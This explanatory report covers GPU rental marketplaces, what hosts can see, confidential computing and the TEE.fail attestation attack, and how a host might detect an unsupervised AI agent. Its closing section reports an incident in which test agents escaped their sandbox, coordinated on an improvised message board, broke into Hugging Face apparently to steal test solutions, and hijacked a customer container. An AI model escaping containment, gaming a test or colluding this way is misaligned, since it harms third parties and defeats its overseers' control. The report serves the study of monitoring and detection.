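| Processes, system calls and memory | Readable | Hidden; the host sees one virtual machine and its total resource use |
| Printed output | Readable | Probably still readable |
| Network addresses, timing and volume | Visible | Visible |
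| Network content | Readable if unencrypted or if the host's gateway decrypts it | The same, unless encryption ends inside the virtual machine |
| GPU processes and memory | Readable with some work | Hidden |
| GPU telemetry | Readable | Performance counters off, and the host's driver can't read the card |
| Power at the socket | Measurable | Measurable |

Servers often have a small management computer that can read temperatures and other hardware data even when the main system is off. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU in confidential mode gives this computer only basic information about the card's health. The host therefore can't use it to get the readings missing from the driver, but can still put a current probe on the GPU's power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp could usually tell training from inference with such a probe.

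Encryption doesn't stop a host from shutting the job down. Nertney and Mandakolathur list cutting the power or the network connection among the attacks that confidential mode cannot prevent. The encryption keys disappear when the virtual machine stops, so the host would interrupt the work without gaining access to it.

### Which machines can offer it

Most small hosts can't offer encrypted GPU rentals because they don't have the hardware. Akash requires an AMD EPYC (Milan or later) or Intel Xeon (Sapphire Rapids or later) server processor. The GPU also has to support confidential mode. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 cover Hopper cards, the B200, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 meets neither requirement.

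A tenant can also choose the wrong setting. `tee: cpu` encrypts the virtual machine's memory, but the deployment may still include a GPU, which would run the tenant's model without confidential protection.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's release notes, an encrypted virtual machine can use either one Hopper GPU or all eight in a server, with unencrypted links between the eight. A tenant who splits a large model across eight H100s therefore sends intermediate results over connections that the host could physically reach. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt these links, though the August 2025 software still allowed only one GPU per encrypted virtual machine.

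Akash Network still calls the feature experimental and tells users to expect breaking changes. Its host guide contains a test deployment in an older format that names AMD's technology, although AEP-83 replaced that format with the choices `cpu` and `cpu-gpu`. As of its last update in June 2026, AEP-83 also listed an unsolved software problem with GPUs on Intel's TDX. Osuri warns that few hosts offer the feature so far and that some tenants may receive no bids.

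Tenants who do find a host lose fairly little speed. Akash Network puts the overhead of memory encryption at about 1% to 5%, with some extra for the GPU depending on the job. According to Osuri, the transfer limit on Hopper cards slows loading a model more than using it.

### Encrypted machines on Lium

Akash gives each encrypted pod its own virtual machine, while Lium's *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)* instructs hosts to run Lium's node software and tenants' containers inside a single encrypted machine. The host supplies the hardware but has no command-line access to that machine. Files go on an encrypted disk, so they don't have to fit in memory as they do on Akash.

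Lium's validators, the participants who test hosts' machines for the network, also compare each machine's measurement with the one Lium publishes for the current software. If a host turns on the page for live logs, the measurement changes and the validators reject the machine. Tenants benefit from this check without verifying the report themselves, but they have to trust the validators and the label that marks a machine as encrypted. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, tenants can also run NVIDIA's own verifier from inside the container.

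Only hosts with Intel processors that support TDX can take part, and an earlier version of Lium's guide excludes consumer GPUs. Lium pays hosts of certain eight-GPU servers for idle time only if they run a verified encrypted machine, offer GPU profiling or split the GPUs between tenants, so a host can collect the payment without encrypting anything.

Other marketplaces have similar systems. Manifold Labs gives each host an encrypted virtual machine that can start only after Intel's key service has verified the hardware. On Akash, the container starts first and the tenant verifies it afterwards. io.net rents out virtual machines with H200 GPUs, and its guide *Confidential Compute Attestation* shows tenants how to check that the cards are genuine and have confidential features switched on.

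### Hosts can open their own machines

Confidential computing protects best against an attacker who controls the software but can't touch the hardware. It protects less well against a marketplace host, who usually owns the machine and may have physical access to it.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and processor and records the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than 1,000 US dollars, while earlier work had put the cost at about 170,000 dollars.

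The weakness is that the same data, stored at the same memory address under the same key, always looks the same after encryption. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including the one a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports.

With that key they could sign false reports. They also took a confidential-computing report from a GPU in a different computer and passed it off as their own. A tenant who checked every signature correctly could then receive a valid-looking result from a machine that encrypted nothing. Attestation is supposed to catch a dishonest host, so this is worse for tenants than a leak of one program's memory.

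The equipment is cheap, but the attack takes considerable skill. The researchers had to work out how the server spreads data across its memory modules and then modify its operating system. Few hosts who rent out a spare server could do that. However, a stolen key can sign reports for other machines, so a dishonest host might not have to carry out the attack itself.

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix their processors' vulnerability to physical attacks on the DDR5 memory bus. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that research on these attacks does not change the company's position that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that both companies responded the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on an older type of memory.

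NVIDIA's position is less clear. Two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against devices on memory connections among the goals of confidential mode. Chuang and colleagues' device fits that description. But in the same paper, they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope and leave protecting the virtual machine's memory to the processor makers.

A software update will not solve the problem. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors that way, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that uses only software to extract the secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan processors, the oldest generation that Akash accepts.

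The marketplaces have promised more than this evidence supports. Osuri claimed in the announcement that memory encryption makes data inaccessible even to people with physical access to the machine, although TEE.fail had shown otherwise months earlier. Lium made a similar claim in an earlier version of its guide, but in the current version it says only that the processor encrypts the memory.

Chuang and colleagues point out that processor makers expect a trusted operator to guard the building, while many blockchain networks admit anyone whose machine passes attestation. Some networks have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure data centre or by accepting only particular processors. Either measure would make the attack harder. But a tenant would again have to trust whoever runs the building, and a host with a server at home would probably not qualify.

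### Agents in encrypted machines

A tenant might want to run an AI agent that the host can neither read nor alter. Osuri gives the example of an autonomous agent that handles clients' personal information and has to follow privacy rules, though he doesn't describe a project that has run one this way.

In the loop-only layout, `tee: cpu` would be enough to protect the agent's records and passwords in memory, though the company running the remote model would still receive the agent's prompts. An agent with a local model would need `cpu-gpu`.

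Protecting the agent from the host does not stop the tenant from changing it. On Akash, whoever controls the lease's wallet can replace the agent by updating the manifest, or close the lease. An outsider who wants proof that nobody has changed the agent needs a report that covers its code. Wang and colleagues' design could provide that proof for the image and settings, but not for instructions or code that the agent downloads after it starts.

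## What hosts are permitted to look at and what they do in practice

Most small hosts don't have the hardware to encrypt a tenant's memory, so only the marketplace's terms, the law and the hosts' own restraint limit what they look at. Those terms range from a ban on access to a warning that tenants should assume the host can see everything.

### A ban at TensorDock and an older one at Runpod

TensorDock, another GPU marketplace, explicitly bars hosts in its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) from accessing a tenant's data, or any service the tenant is using, without TensorDock's written consent. The agreement defines customer data as all data, software and information that a tenant's actions place on the machine, so the ban should cover a training script, a log or an agent's notes. The host must also keep this information confidential and accept liability for losses if it doesn't.

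The agreement doesn't mention GPU telemetry, and a host could argue that a temperature reading concerns its own hardware. A host isn't penalized for downtime when its security policies interrupt a tenant over malicious network traffic, so hosts are expected to watch for such traffic. A host may also ask to end the contract if there is documented evidence that the tenant is doing something illegal. To respect the ban on access, the host would have to gather that evidence from outside the container, such as from connection records or complaints.

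Runpod gave tenants a similar assurance in an older FAQ, which said its terms prohibited hosts from trying to inspect "your pod data or usage patterns in any way". This wording arguably went further than TensorDock's, because usage patterns could include how busy the GPU is over time. A newer Runpod guide, *Keeping Data Secure*, does not include that statement. It says Runpod "does not actively monitor workloads" on Secure Cloud, which uses data centres run by vetted partners, but this describes only Runpod's own conduct. Runpod's contracts with hosts may still contain the prohibition.

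Runpod's *Data Processing Agreement* restricts the partners by barring Runpod and its sub-processors, the companies that handle personal data on its behalf, from using tenants' personal data for their own purposes. But the agreement binds Runpod only if the tenant signs and submits it, and it does not protect model weights or source code that contain no personal data. It also excludes logs and telemetry that the service generates automatically, which Runpod may use for its own business, including to investigate unlawful use.

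Runpod's guide recommends encrypted storage so that someone who gains access to a disk can't read the files. But according to the data processing agreement, Amazon Web Services and the Secure Cloud data centres provide that encryption. It therefore does little to protect files from the data centre itself, whose kernel has to handle the decrypted files while an ordinary container runs.

### Two levels of agreement at Vast.ai

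Vast.ai hosts commit to isolating and protecting tenants' data under the company's data-protection policy, and to using the rented hardware for nothing else. This is less specific than TensorDock's ban, so a host that opened a log to find out why a container kept crashing could claim to be maintaining the service.

Vetted data centres sign an expanded hosting agreement that includes a separate data processing agreement, according to Vast.ai's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. Vast.ai also documents their ownership, identity and source of funds.

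Vast.ai is inconsistent about which certificates these data centres need. Its compliance page sets the minimum as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. *Datacenter Status*, in Vast.ai's documentation, accepts any one of four certificates. The recruitment page, *Become a Certified Data Center*, encourages certificates but does not strictly require them. A tenant who needs a certified host should therefore ask to see the certificate, which Vast.ai offers to provide.

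Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement*, which is part of the terms of service for tenants, requires Vast.ai to have a written contract with each subprocessor, protecting personal data at least as well as the agreement itself. An ordinary host that stores a tenant's customer list would seem to be a subprocessor. But Vast.ai mentions a separate agreement only for data centres, so a tenant with personal data would need to know whether the standard hosting agreement offers the same protection.

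### Akash and Lium leave the choice to tenants

"With Akash, you decide who you want to trust," according to Akash Network's *How does Security work on Akash?* (2024). A tenant can limit bids to hosts with certain audited attributes, such as a particular data centre. An auditor reviews the host and signs its attributes on the blockchain, and the tenant chooses which auditors to trust. Anyone on the network can act as an auditor, so a signature's reliability depends on who signed it. The signature confirms the host's attributes, but it does not forbid the host from reading a container or show whether it does.

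Lium tells tenants to assume that the host can access any machine that is not labeled as encrypted. This advice does not give hosts permission to look, but tenants who follow it will lose less if a host does.

### Who would notice a breach

TensorDock can enforce its uptime rules because its monitoring service checks whether machines are online. An unplanned disconnection of two minutes can cost a host five hours of the machine's earnings. The agreement describes no similar check for hosts reading tenants' files. If TensorDock discovered a serious breach, it could immediately close the host's account and seize previous earnings. But hosts agree to withdraw their money at least once a month, so there may be little left to seize.

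Other safeguards also depend on someone discovering the access. Vast.ai must notify a tenant without undue delay once it or a subprocessor becomes aware of a personal-data breach. This could work well if an outsider breaks into a host's server, but a host that deliberately reads the data would have to report itself. The tenant is unlikely to notice either, since most inspection by the host's root user leaves few signs in the container.

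Audits would rarely reveal that a host had run a single command. Vast.ai normally answers an audit request with its latest SOC 2 report, an outside assessment of a company's security controls. Runpod provides information once a year and allows an inspection, at the tenant's expense, only if the tenant can document that the information is inadequate.

Tenants may not know the name of a host they suspect, although Nanos, Nishball and Patel note in SemiAnalysis's *ClusterMAX 2.0* ratings that Vast.ai tenants can track data centres by an ID number. *ClusterMAX 2.0* also reports that Runpod customers compare getting a good machine to spinning a roulette wheel because they don't know whose hardware they will get. Runpod may keep some sub-processors' names confidential until a tenant signs a non-disclosure agreement.

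Runpod accepts little responsibility for its Community Cloud, where independent hosts rent out machines. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Runpod No Responsibility for Community Cloud Hosts*, an archived record of Runpod's terms from July 2026, disclaims any responsibility for what hosts do. In another clause archived by ConductAtlas (2026), Runpod calls itself "only the venue" and says it is not a party to dealings between hosts and tenants. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service*, Runpod limits its liability to 100 US dollars or what the tenant paid over the previous six months, whichever is less.

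According to older Runpod documentation, the company required identity verification from every Community Cloud host and additional agreements from larger ones. Runpod has since stopped accepting new hosts because its data centres now offer enough variety and availability, according to a summary of McKeag's *An update on the Community Cloud hosting application process*. The summary does not attribute the decision to misconduct by hosts.

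Vast.ai argues that hosts have little reason to look. It says they need time to earn verified status, risk their reputation if they misuse data, and would have to spend money to find valuable datasets. The last point is reasonable for large collections of unfamiliar files, but API keys are easier to search for and can be valuable immediately. Misuse threatens a host's reputation only if someone can discover it and trace it to that host.

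### US interception law

The US Wiretap Act generally makes it illegal to intentionally intercept the contents of electronic communications. Section 2511 of title 18 of the US Code includes an exception for officers, employees and agents of a communications provider whose facilities carry the messages. They may intercept a message in the normal course of their work if doing so is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property.

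This exception therefore gives a plausible defence to a host that briefly records traffic to trace an attack on its router, but not to one that saves a tenant's prompts out of curiosity. The same section's ban on random monitoring applies only to public services that carry the human voice, and it allows mechanical or quality checks.

It is unsettled how the exception applies to a hobbyist. The law defines an electronic communication service as one that lets its users send or receive messages. The hobbyist rents out a computer with an internet connection, and a court might decide that the marketplace is the provider instead. The hobbyist could then claim to be the marketplace's agent, but that would be harder to argue on Runpod, which describes itself as only a venue.

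The Act also allows interception if one party to the communication has consented in advance, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another wrong. Some US states require consent from every party. A host on Lium might argue that its tenant accepted the risk after reading the warning, but a tenant can know that a host is able to read messages without consenting to it.

Interception concerns messages in transit, so reading stored files generally doesn't count. Other US laws, including the Stored Communications Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, restrict unauthorized access to stored messages and computers. How they apply to a host is also uncertain, because the host owns the computer but has rented its use to someone else.

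### EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Storing data counts as processing, so a host can be a processor without opening a file.

Suppose a shop rents a GPU through Vast.ai to analyse its customers' emails. The shop is the controller, Vast.ai is its processor, and the host is probably a subprocessor. Article 28 requires a contract that limits Vast.ai to the shop's documented instructions, and Vast.ai must impose the same data-protection obligations on the host. If the host reads the emails to find customers for its own business, the law treats it as a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal basis, which it is unlikely to have.

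The GDPR can apply to hobbyist hosts. It exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities, but renting a machine to strangers for money is hard to describe that way. A host based in the EU can be covered even if its tenant is in the United States.

The bigger uncertainty is who signs the data processing agreement that the GDPR requires. Creating an Akash lease does not ordinarily involve signing one, and the tenant and host may have no marketplace company as an intermediary and know each other only by wallet address. The GDPR requires the controller to be a person or organization, so if software controls the tenant's wallet, the host may not be able to tell who the controller is.

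A plain reading of these rules gives different answers for different kinds of inspection:

| What the host does | TensorDock's agreement | US Wiretap Act | GDPR, if personal data is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks GPU temperature and power | Probably allowed | Does not apply, because the readings contain no messages | Usually does not apply to the readings alone |
| Records traffic to trace an attack | Partly anticipated, but recording contents may require consent | The provider exception may apply | May be justified as a security measure within the tenant's instructions |
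| Opens a tenant's files out of curiosity | Forbidden without TensorDock's written consent | Generally does not apply to stored files, though other laws may | Breaks the requirement to follow the tenant's instructions |
| Captures prompts in transit to sell them | Forbidden without TensorDock's written consent | Probably illegal | Makes the host a controller and is probably illegal |

### What hosts are known to do

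The marketplaces' instructions to hosts are mostly about keeping their machines working. Vast.ai makes hosts responsible for driver conflicts, faulty GPUs and blocked network ports. Hosts also need enough power and cooling for GPUs that may run near full capacity throughout a rental. The hosting software shows hosts their machines' errors on a page, and a machine's reliability score can fall if it loses its connection or a tenant's container won't start. These rules give hosts a financial reason to watch load, heat and crashes, but not to read prompts.

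Vast.ai tells hosts to test a machine by renting it themselves and starting a standard PyTorch container. This lets them check the GPU, remote login and ports without touching a tenant's container. One of Vast.ai's common questions comes from a host who wants to delete old tenant jobs that are taking up disk space. Vast.ai suggests clearing Docker's build cache and unused images instead. So hosts do notice what tenants leave on their disks, though they may check only the files' age and size.

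The clearest evidence of hosts examining individual tenants' workloads comes from Akash, which has one script that cleans up stuck processes and another that closes leases based on the name of their container image. Neither script searches a tenant's files or conversations.

These instructions show what marketplaces expect from hosts, but not what hosts do in private. The published rules and guides from TensorDock, Runpod, Vast.ai, Akash Network and Lium describe no verified case of a host reading a tenant's private data. Vast.ai claims a six-year record with "no major incidents" but does not define the term. A host that copied a file and never used it would probably not appear in such a record. A marketplace would be more likely to hear about a host that ran up charges on a stolen API key, but only if the tenant could trace the theft to the rented machine.

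## Whether an autonomous agent could be told apart from ordinary jobs

A host that suspects a tenant of running an unsupervised AI agent has to establish that the container holds an agent loop and that no person authorized the agent or is directing it. The loop is easier to find when more of the agent is on the host's machine. Evidence of whether a person authorized the agent or is directing it may not be on that machine.

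### A model server with the agent elsewhere

Ready-made tools exist for the model-only layout, in which the agent's loop runs on another computer. deeflect's *vasted* starts a model server on a rented Vast.ai GPU and gives the tenant a stable address for requests. It also has an automation mode for agents and software tests, which needs no person at the keyboard.

Through most of its channels, the host sees only an ordinary inference server. But a host that can read the requests would probably recognize an agent after a few of them, because an agent loop typically sends the model a list of tools and the results of earlier steps. The host could also learn about actions it can't observe directly, such as a command run on the tenant's laptop, because the output is usually included in the next request.

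If the requests are encrypted, the host can see only their size and timing. An agent's requests tend to grow, and each may arrive within seconds of the previous answer. A coding assistant produces the same pattern even while a user is watching it. A long chat also produces growing requests, though people usually take longer to reply. A batch job can send requests around the clock, faster than a person could, but they are more likely to be unrelated to each other and similar in length.

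### An agent loop that calls an outside model

In the loop-only layout, where the model runs elsewhere, the rented GPU has almost nothing to do. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) notes that local computing and memory use stay low when the computation happens elsewhere. An idle GPU is odd on a rented machine, but it isn't enough to identify an agent, because the tenant may have finished a job and forgotten to end the rental. The host would learn more from CPU, system memory and network activity.

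Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured how a programming agent uses processor and memory. They gave Claude Code 144 tasks, each in its own container on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The agent called a remote model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 33 runs and used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU in the other 111. The researchers sampled processor and memory use once a second and recorded the time of every tool call, but they did not record GPU counters.

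With the remote model, the agent used an average of 13.2% of a single core. Its memory use started at about 183 MB and stayed near that level while it waited for the model. Running tests or installing packages could raise it to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for a second or two. Tool calls took 28.5% of the time, but 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB happened during them. A host can collect these readings from the kernel's control groups without opening the container, but it would miss most of the bursts if it checked only once a minute.

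Zheng and colleagues compare the agents with other cloud workloads. Memory use peaks at two to three times the average in microservices, the small programs that make up many web applications, and stays close to the average in batch jobs. For agents they give a peak of 15.4 times the average, but that figure comes from the most extreme task, which peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. At the other extreme, one task peaked at only 197 MB, barely above the usual starting level, so a detector that looked for memory bursts would have missed it.

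An agent's resource use also changes from run to run. When the researchers repeated one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time. A host therefore couldn't record an agent once and expect the next run to match.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports a similar rhythm in the sandboxes that the AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents. After setup, the processor works in short bursts between the model's replies, while the sandbox keeps its memory and files. The two studies make it plausible that agents that write and run code follow this pattern, but neither shows that only agents do. The memory bursts come from test programs and package installers, which human programmers and automated testing services also run.

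Network records can help the host distinguish an agent from a programmer testing code, because the agent loop has to contact a model service before every command and the programmer doesn't. But a coding assistant makes the same calls, and so does a script that uses a model to label thousands of documents. To tell an agent from these, the host would have to read the loop's code, its logs or the messages it exchanges with the model.

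### Model, tools and actions on one machine

The host has access to all of the model, the tools and the actions only in the self-contained layout. According to *AgentPProf* (2026), one agent run may switch hundreds of times between calling the model and carrying out the model's instructions.

On the host's machine, this appears as alternating GPU and CPU work, the pattern described in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026). The balance between the two varies widely. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five kinds of work on two machines, running each five times with a model on the local GPU. The table gives the share of total time spent on one main activity for each kind of work.

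| Work | Activity measured | RTX PRO 6000 machine | H200 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a large document collection | Searching the documents on the processor | 81% to 83% | Up to 89% |
| Solving maths problems with an online calculator | Running the model on the GPU | About 88% | 77% |
| Answering questions from web pages | Summarizing the pages on the processor | 48% to 55% | 40% to 45% |
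| Programming | Running commands and code | 25% to 38% | Up to 65% |
| Chemistry with heavy molecules | Calculating molecular shapes on the processor | 85% | 88% |

The GPU would therefore be busy for most of the maths task but only a small part of the document search. The same programming agent also looks different on different hardware, because a faster GPU finishes its work sooner and then sits idle until the processor finishes. If a tenant ran many agents on one GPU, some could use it while others ran their tools, and the gaps in GPU activity might disappear.

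A container can alternate between GPU and processor without running an agent. In the document and web tasks, an ordinary Python program follows a fixed sequence, and the model never decides what to do next. Raj and colleagues based the web task on the search feature of popular chatbots, so a host that flagged every container with this pattern would flag those chatbots too.

*AgentLens* (2026) suggests that a more specific profile may be possible. It finds that each agent framework, the software package on which a developer builds an agent, has fairly stable patterns in how its memory use grows and how it starts other programs. Total resource use is less reliable because a high memory reading may come from the framework, one demanding tool or repeated failed attempts.

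A host with root access could usually identify an agent's framework from the container's installed packages, but that would rarely be grounds for suspicion. LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI are widely used, and Vast.ai invites tenants to run agents built with them on its page *AI Agents*.

Tracing tools such as AgentSight provide the most specific evidence by linking what the model writes to what the container does next. If a command in the model's reply runs a moment later and its output appears in the next prompt, an agent loop is almost certainly running. An encrypted deployment would hide most of this.

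### Features that other jobs share

Many of the features that might lead a host to suspect an agent also appear in other common workloads:

| Feature | Chatbot | Coding assistant | Batch job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU busy in bursts, with gaps | Common with few users | Common | Possible if it waits for data |
| GPU nearly idle | Yes, if the model is remote | Yes, if the model is remote | Yes, if it needs only the processor |
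| Requests that keep growing | Common in long conversations | Common | Unusual |
| Short bursts of memory use | Possible with search or other tools | Common | Possible |
| Repeated tests and package installs | Unusual | Common | Common in automated software testing |
| Work throughout the night | Possible with users in several time zones | Possible if the user leaves it running | Common |
| Model output followed by matching commands | Only with tools | Common | Possible if a script runs code the model writes |

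A coding assistant is the hardest ordinary job to rule out because it often uses an agent loop too. Claude Code's behavior in Zheng and colleagues' measurements came from reading files, running tests and editing code, and it would do much the same for a programmer who approved every step. In 85% of the runs with the remote model, it ran the same test command at least three times in a row. With the local model, it once ran the same command 56 times in a row. Few people would repeat a command that many times by hand, but a simple script could.

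### Who is in charge

An agent can run unsupervised and still be authorized, as when a programmer gives it a task in the evening and goes home. A runaway agent, as the term is used here, is one that no responsible person has authorized and nobody is directing. Both agents could run the same code, use the same model and produce the same GPU readings.

Large numbers of unattended agents can also be legitimate. A typical container task on DeepSeek's system creates thousands of sandboxes, too many for anyone to follow each one as it runs. Software renting the machine is not suspicious in itself either, since Vast.ai advertises its service to AI agents that choose and pay for their own computing.

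Authorization depends on what people have permitted, so the host needs evidence that connects the agent to those people. The most direct evidence is text, and a host might find the original instructions, recent messages from a user or a note that limits what the agent may do. It might also find the agent's own explanation of why it is ignoring that limit. But instructions in a file don't show who wrote them, and an agent may receive permission through a channel outside the container. A long record can be hard to interpret even when it is complete. AgentPProf notes that a series of prompts may be one task or several, and that the running software doesn't mark where one task ends.

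Knowing who owns an account can help distinguish an autonomous agent from an ordinary job if someone can contact the owner and confirm the work. A marketplace with customer accounts is better placed to do this than a host, which may know only a wallet address or an identification number. A valid account doesn't show that the owner approved the job, since an agent could be using a stolen key or spending its owner's money on something the owner never requested.

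The other kind of evidence is behaviour over a longer period. Suppose an agent keeps renting machines after its owner has cancelled the project, earns the money to pay for them and moves its files whenever a host closes a lease. That would be much stronger evidence than one night of activity. An ordinary script can also renew rentals and restart failed jobs, so continuing after the cancellation is stronger evidence than renewing rentals automatically. A single host would see only what happened on its own machines. Unlike ROME's developers, it also wouldn't normally know what the agent had been asked to do.

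### How often a flag would be right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Vast.ai advertises more than 700,000 transactions a month but doesn't define a transaction. *Vast.ai Review 2026* (2026), from the file-storage company Fast.io, calls them GPU rental transactions. The example below treats each as one rental, although some tenants probably make many of them.

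Suppose that seven of the 700,000 rentals, or one in 100,000, are runaway agents, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 3.06% of the other rentals. The false-positive rate of an agent detector is unknown, so the 3.06% comes from Rahman and Tajdari's training detector. They measured it on 30-second windows, while the detector here tests each rental once.

On average, the detector would flag 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 of the runaway agents. It would also flag 0.0306 × 699,993 ≈ 21,420 ordinary rentals. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged rental really is a runaway agent:

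P(runaway | flag) = P(flag | runaway) × P(runaway) / P(flag)

= (0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.0306 × 0.99999)

≈ 0.00031

Only about one flag in 3,200 would be right. If checking a flag took ten minutes, the marketplace would need about 3,570 hours of work a month, or more than 20 full-time employees, to find six or seven agents.

A single host with 50 rentals a month would get about 18 false flags a year, but at the assumed rate it would have a runaway agent on its machines only about once in 167 years.

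The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common runaway agents are. If they made up 1% of rentals, about one flag in four would be right with the same detector. If there were only seven runaway agents, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary rental in 105,000 for half of its flags to be right.

Even a perfect detector of agent loops would not solve this problem. If 5% of ordinary rentals ran authorized agents, it would flag about 35,000 of them along with the seven runaways, so only about one in 5,000 flagged agents would be a runaway. To do better, the detector would need information that differs between authorized and unauthorized agents.

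### Adding another signal

A host or marketplace can improve the odds by combining evidence. Suppose it checks each flagged rental for a second sign, such as an outside complaint about the container's traffic. Assume that this sign appears for 90% of runaway agents and 1% of ordinary rentals. These rates are also invented for the example. If the two signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from the first makes a false alarm from the second no more likely, the results improve quickly:

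| Evidence required | Runaway agents found, of 7 | Ordinary rentals flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 6.65 | About 21,420 | 1 in 3,200 |
| First detector and one independent signal | 5.99 | About 214 | 1 in 37 |
| First detector and two independent signals | 5.39 | About 2 | 7 in 10 |

Requiring one extra signal reduces the monthly checking from about 3,570 hours to 37. However, more runaway agents go undetected, because each must trigger every signal to be flagged.

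Real signals are often not independent. A GPU monitor might flag a web scraper because it alternates between the GPU and the CPU, and a network monitor might flag it again because it visits many websites. If the second signal appeared in half of the ordinary rentals the first flagged, about 10,700 false flags would remain, and only one flag in 1,800 would be right. Two technical measurements of the same behaviour are therefore weaker evidence than one measurement plus a different kind of evidence, such as an account owner's statement that the rental isn't theirs.

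### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model library Hugging Face. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. They escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Redwood Research, which investigated with the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that 700 of them later joined the attack.

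Hugging Face was defending its own servers, and OpenAI was running its own agents and had their records, so neither company was in the position of an independent GPU host. The case still shows which records helped people recognize an agent and find out who was responsible for it.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which exposed it alone. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task it says would usually take days.

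*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Many of the details came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside sandbox the agents had taken over. The company matched these with logs from its data-processing machines, API and pods. An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of the encrypted material.

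In its first account, published on July 16, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. It did not yet know which model the system used or that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for open services on other machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the sweep to the agents and decided the test could continue.

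On July 19, after the break-in, another alert flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked credentials used in the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies also found the same Artifactory address and outside account in their records, though neither company's records had been enough on their own to show the connection.

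The closest parallel to a marketplace host is Modal Labs, a cloud company whose customers run software on its machines. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that a customer's asset was hacked. According to OpenAI, an agent exploited a public application in the customer's container, gained root access inside the container and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its platform's isolation held.

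On a marketplace, a host in that position would have had a legitimate tenant with a valid account and an unchanged deployment description. The tenant had authorized the rental but not the agents using it. Checks made before the rental began would not have revealed the agents, though new processes and unusual outgoing connections might have.

### Whether readable text makes it easy

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that AI companies could have caught this sort of behaviour by reading what their agents wrote. He told Fortune (2026) that analysing logs and traces "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Good evidence supports his view. After the incident, OpenAI ran its automated review system on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. METR (2026) found that agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack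 was outside their assigned tasks, and joined it anyway.

The same approach could work well on a marketplace when the host can read the agent's full record. A language model could search that record for statements like those, or for a plan to avoid being shut down, much faster than a person could. A tenant's GPU readings would never contain such explicit evidence.

The opposing view is that readable text can still be ambiguous. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert, knew which test the agents were taking and decided not to stop it. Since the test required agents to exploit software, the staff should have expected some alarming commands. A security researcher could legitimately rent a machine on a marketplace and give an agent similar work.

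Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety systems blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. Even with access to the text, those systems couldn't distinguish the investigators from an attacker.

OpenAI's successful review was also an easier test than a host would face, because the company chose records from an incident it already knew about. The review shows that the system can recognize dangerous actions, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary agents the system would flag across hundreds of thousands of rentals.

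A host that can read the text can fairly easily tell that an agent is running, and often what it is trying to do. The host can tell whether the agent's actions are authorized only if the text includes the agent's assignment or an admission that the agent has exceeded it. A host is most likely to find such an admission in the self-contained layout, where the model's reasoning passes through the host's machine. With a remote model, the provider may keep some or all of that reasoning, and the host may see only the commands that follow.
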